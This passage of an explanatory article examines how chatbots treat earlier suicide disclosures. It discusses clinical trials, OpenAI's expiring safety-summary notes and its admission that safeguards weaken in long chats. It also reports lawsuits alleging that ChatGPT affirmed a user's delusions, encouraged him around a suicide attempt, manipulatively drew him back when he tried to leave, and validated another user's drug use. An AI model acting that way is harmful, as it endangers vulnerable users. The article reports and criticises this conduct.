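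ED-SAFE combined screening, safety planning guidance and regular phone check-ins at eight hospitals (Brown University, 2017). The share of patients who attempted suicide fell by a fifth in relative terms and, according to AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, by 5 percentage points in absolute terms. Screening everyone didn't reduce attempts on its own. Similarly, a chatbot that detects risk more often may achieve little unless something useful follows.

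The SPIRIT trial has the strongest design. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to. One group had a safety planning session in jail, then phone calls from the same clinician over six months. The other had standard care, to which the researchers added a year of monitoring and emergency referral.

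The researchers counted suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, hospital stays related to suicide, and deaths. There were 1.82 such events per person per year in the safety planning group and 3.11 in the other group. The share of people with no events was nearly the same, 45.3% with safety planning and 46.6% without, and the time to the first event didn't differ clearly either. But 3.5% of people in the safety planning group had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% in the other group. The programme seems to have prevented repeated crises more than first ones.

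These figures also show why an old statement about suicide shouldn't be ignored. In the standard-care group, 53% had at least one suicide event by a year after release. The people in this trial were at exceptionally high risk, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone who mentions suicide to a chatbot. But their danger didn't end when the first crisis passed, even though their feelings may have changed from hour to hour.

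None of the trials tested a chatbot, and an ordinary chatbot can't reach someone who stops using it. Even with a clinician calling, only 27% of the SPIRIT group completed the intended four or more calls, although 86% had at least one. The trials also tested the plan and the calls together, so the effect of asking "How are you doing?" on its own is unknown.

Clinicians' follow-up calls are still a useful model. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* found that 10 of 16 programmes included follow-up contact, with between one and eleven contacts. In their calls, clinicians often went through the safety plan again, reassessed the risk and referred the young person for more help if necessary.

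A chatbot could follow the same steps when a user reopens a thread that contains a safety plan, asking how they are now and then whether the plan still works. Safety plans go out of date, as medicine lists do. The friend listed first may have moved away, or the clinic may have changed its number, and a user shouldn't have to discover that while in distress.

### Long chats and OpenAI's expiring notes

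In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. When someone first mentions suicide, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

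This problem depends on the amount of text in a conversation, and a gap in time adds none. It should not affect a man who returns to a thread of six messages after a month. When someone has used one thread as a diary all year, its length weakens the safeguard, and the model may also lack information about how old an earlier statement is.

OpenAI also said in its August statement that it was researching how to carry the warning into other conversations, so that someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat would get a suitable response in the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced the result on 14 May. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a separate model writes a short factual note, which OpenAI calls a safety summary. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations if it is relevant to a serious risk. The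 notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time".

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitate high-risk situations.

| What OpenAI tested | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | Safe responses improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

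The improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. If "50%" is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 30% to 45%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. It says adding the notes had no meaningful effect on which replies users preferred in everyday chats, which is a useful check on whether the notes make the chatbot overly cautious.

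The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a note that wrongly recorded a passing thought as a suicide attempt would carry over into the user's other conversations, and the user might not know why the replies had changed.

OpenAI doesn't say how long the gap between conversations was in either test. They could have followed one another immediately or been weeks apart, and the scores may conceal a large difference between those cases. The tests cover the first of the two errors after a crisis, but they don't count the second, needless alarm about a crisis that has passed, except perhaps indirectly through the comparison of everyday chats.

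The company doesn't publish how long it keeps the notes, though it says mental health experts advised on how long the model should consider earlier context. The model could receive different context about the man with the job application depending on the date and which thread he opens.

| Where he writes | Before the note expires | After the note expires |
|---|---|---|
| The old thread | His own words, and perhaps the note | His own words |
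| A new thread | Perhaps the note | Nothing from the note |

After the safety notes expire, the model could make either error with the same man on the same evening, depending on which thread he uses. In a new thread, it may have no record of 2 March. In the old one, it has his exact words, possibly undated, and may respond as if he had just written them. Ordinary saved memories could reduce this difference, but OpenAI says the safety notes aren't meant to serve as long-term memory.

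There are good reasons for the notes to expire, since people have a strong interest in not being labelled for years because of one bad night, and Kleiman and colleagues' results show that such a night is a poor guide to the person's present state. But a single cut-off fits the evidence badly, because momentary feelings can change within hours while a raised risk can last for months. A dated note could instead become less prominent over time. In the first days, the model might ask directly how the user is, and some months later it might only take more care with a request that would be dangerous for someone at risk.

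### What chat logs and lawsuits show

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. They confirmed that 69 user messages expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often acknowledged the person's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm.

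Because all 19 people had reported harm, the logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots respond badly in general. A language model labeled each message using only that message and the three before it, so it could spot a harmful reply to a recent disclosure but would miss a reply that was harmful only because of something the user had said three weeks earlier.

A 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI covers a man's return to ChatGPT after a suicide attempt. The plaintiff, Michael Lines, is a Californian with bipolar disorder. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, he came to believe in early 2025 that he was Jesus. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, confirmed this belief, spoke to him as God and encouraged him shortly before he attempted suicide in late March. He survived and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

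On 3 April, while still in hospital, Lines allegedly told ChatGPT in the coded language of their earlier conversations that his attempt had failed. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied by asking whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time". Two days later he tried to end contact, and it allegedly drew him back with long messages. On 8 April, when he asked it to help him understand what had happened, it allegedly returned to the story of his divine identity and took credit for his survival.

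Later that month he asked about physical symptoms. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him on 23 April that his pain was proof of his divinity. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT never told him to seek professional care in these conversations, though the complaint's own account of 20 April says that ChatGPT recommended seeing a practitioner.

Lines allegedly used ChatGPT almost daily in April and May, so the gaps between sessions were short. The complaint also refers to stored information and earlier conversations, so some of the old material may have reached the model through its memory feature rather than one reopened thread.

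Timestamps probably wouldn't have prevented the alleged reply of 3 April, because Lines had just mentioned the attempt himself. If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot continued the earlier role-play and coded language but failed to act on the attempt, which should have changed everything it wrote. The models that repeated an old preparation list for a check-up whose date had passed made a similar but far less serious mistake.

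OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). The complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and his lawyers chose which messages to quote.

A second suit concerns risks that a user had mentioned over a longer period. Sam Nelson's parents sued in May 2026, blaming his death on drug advice from ChatGPT. According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, they allege that he had asked it about drugs for months, that it had stored details of his substance abuse, and that it came to validate his behavior. If they are right, the chatbot's access to his history didn't make its replies safer.

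OpenAI told reporters that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company also said in the statement, quoted in The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to real-world help. In a separate case, OpenAI has argued in court that its technology didn't cause the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.
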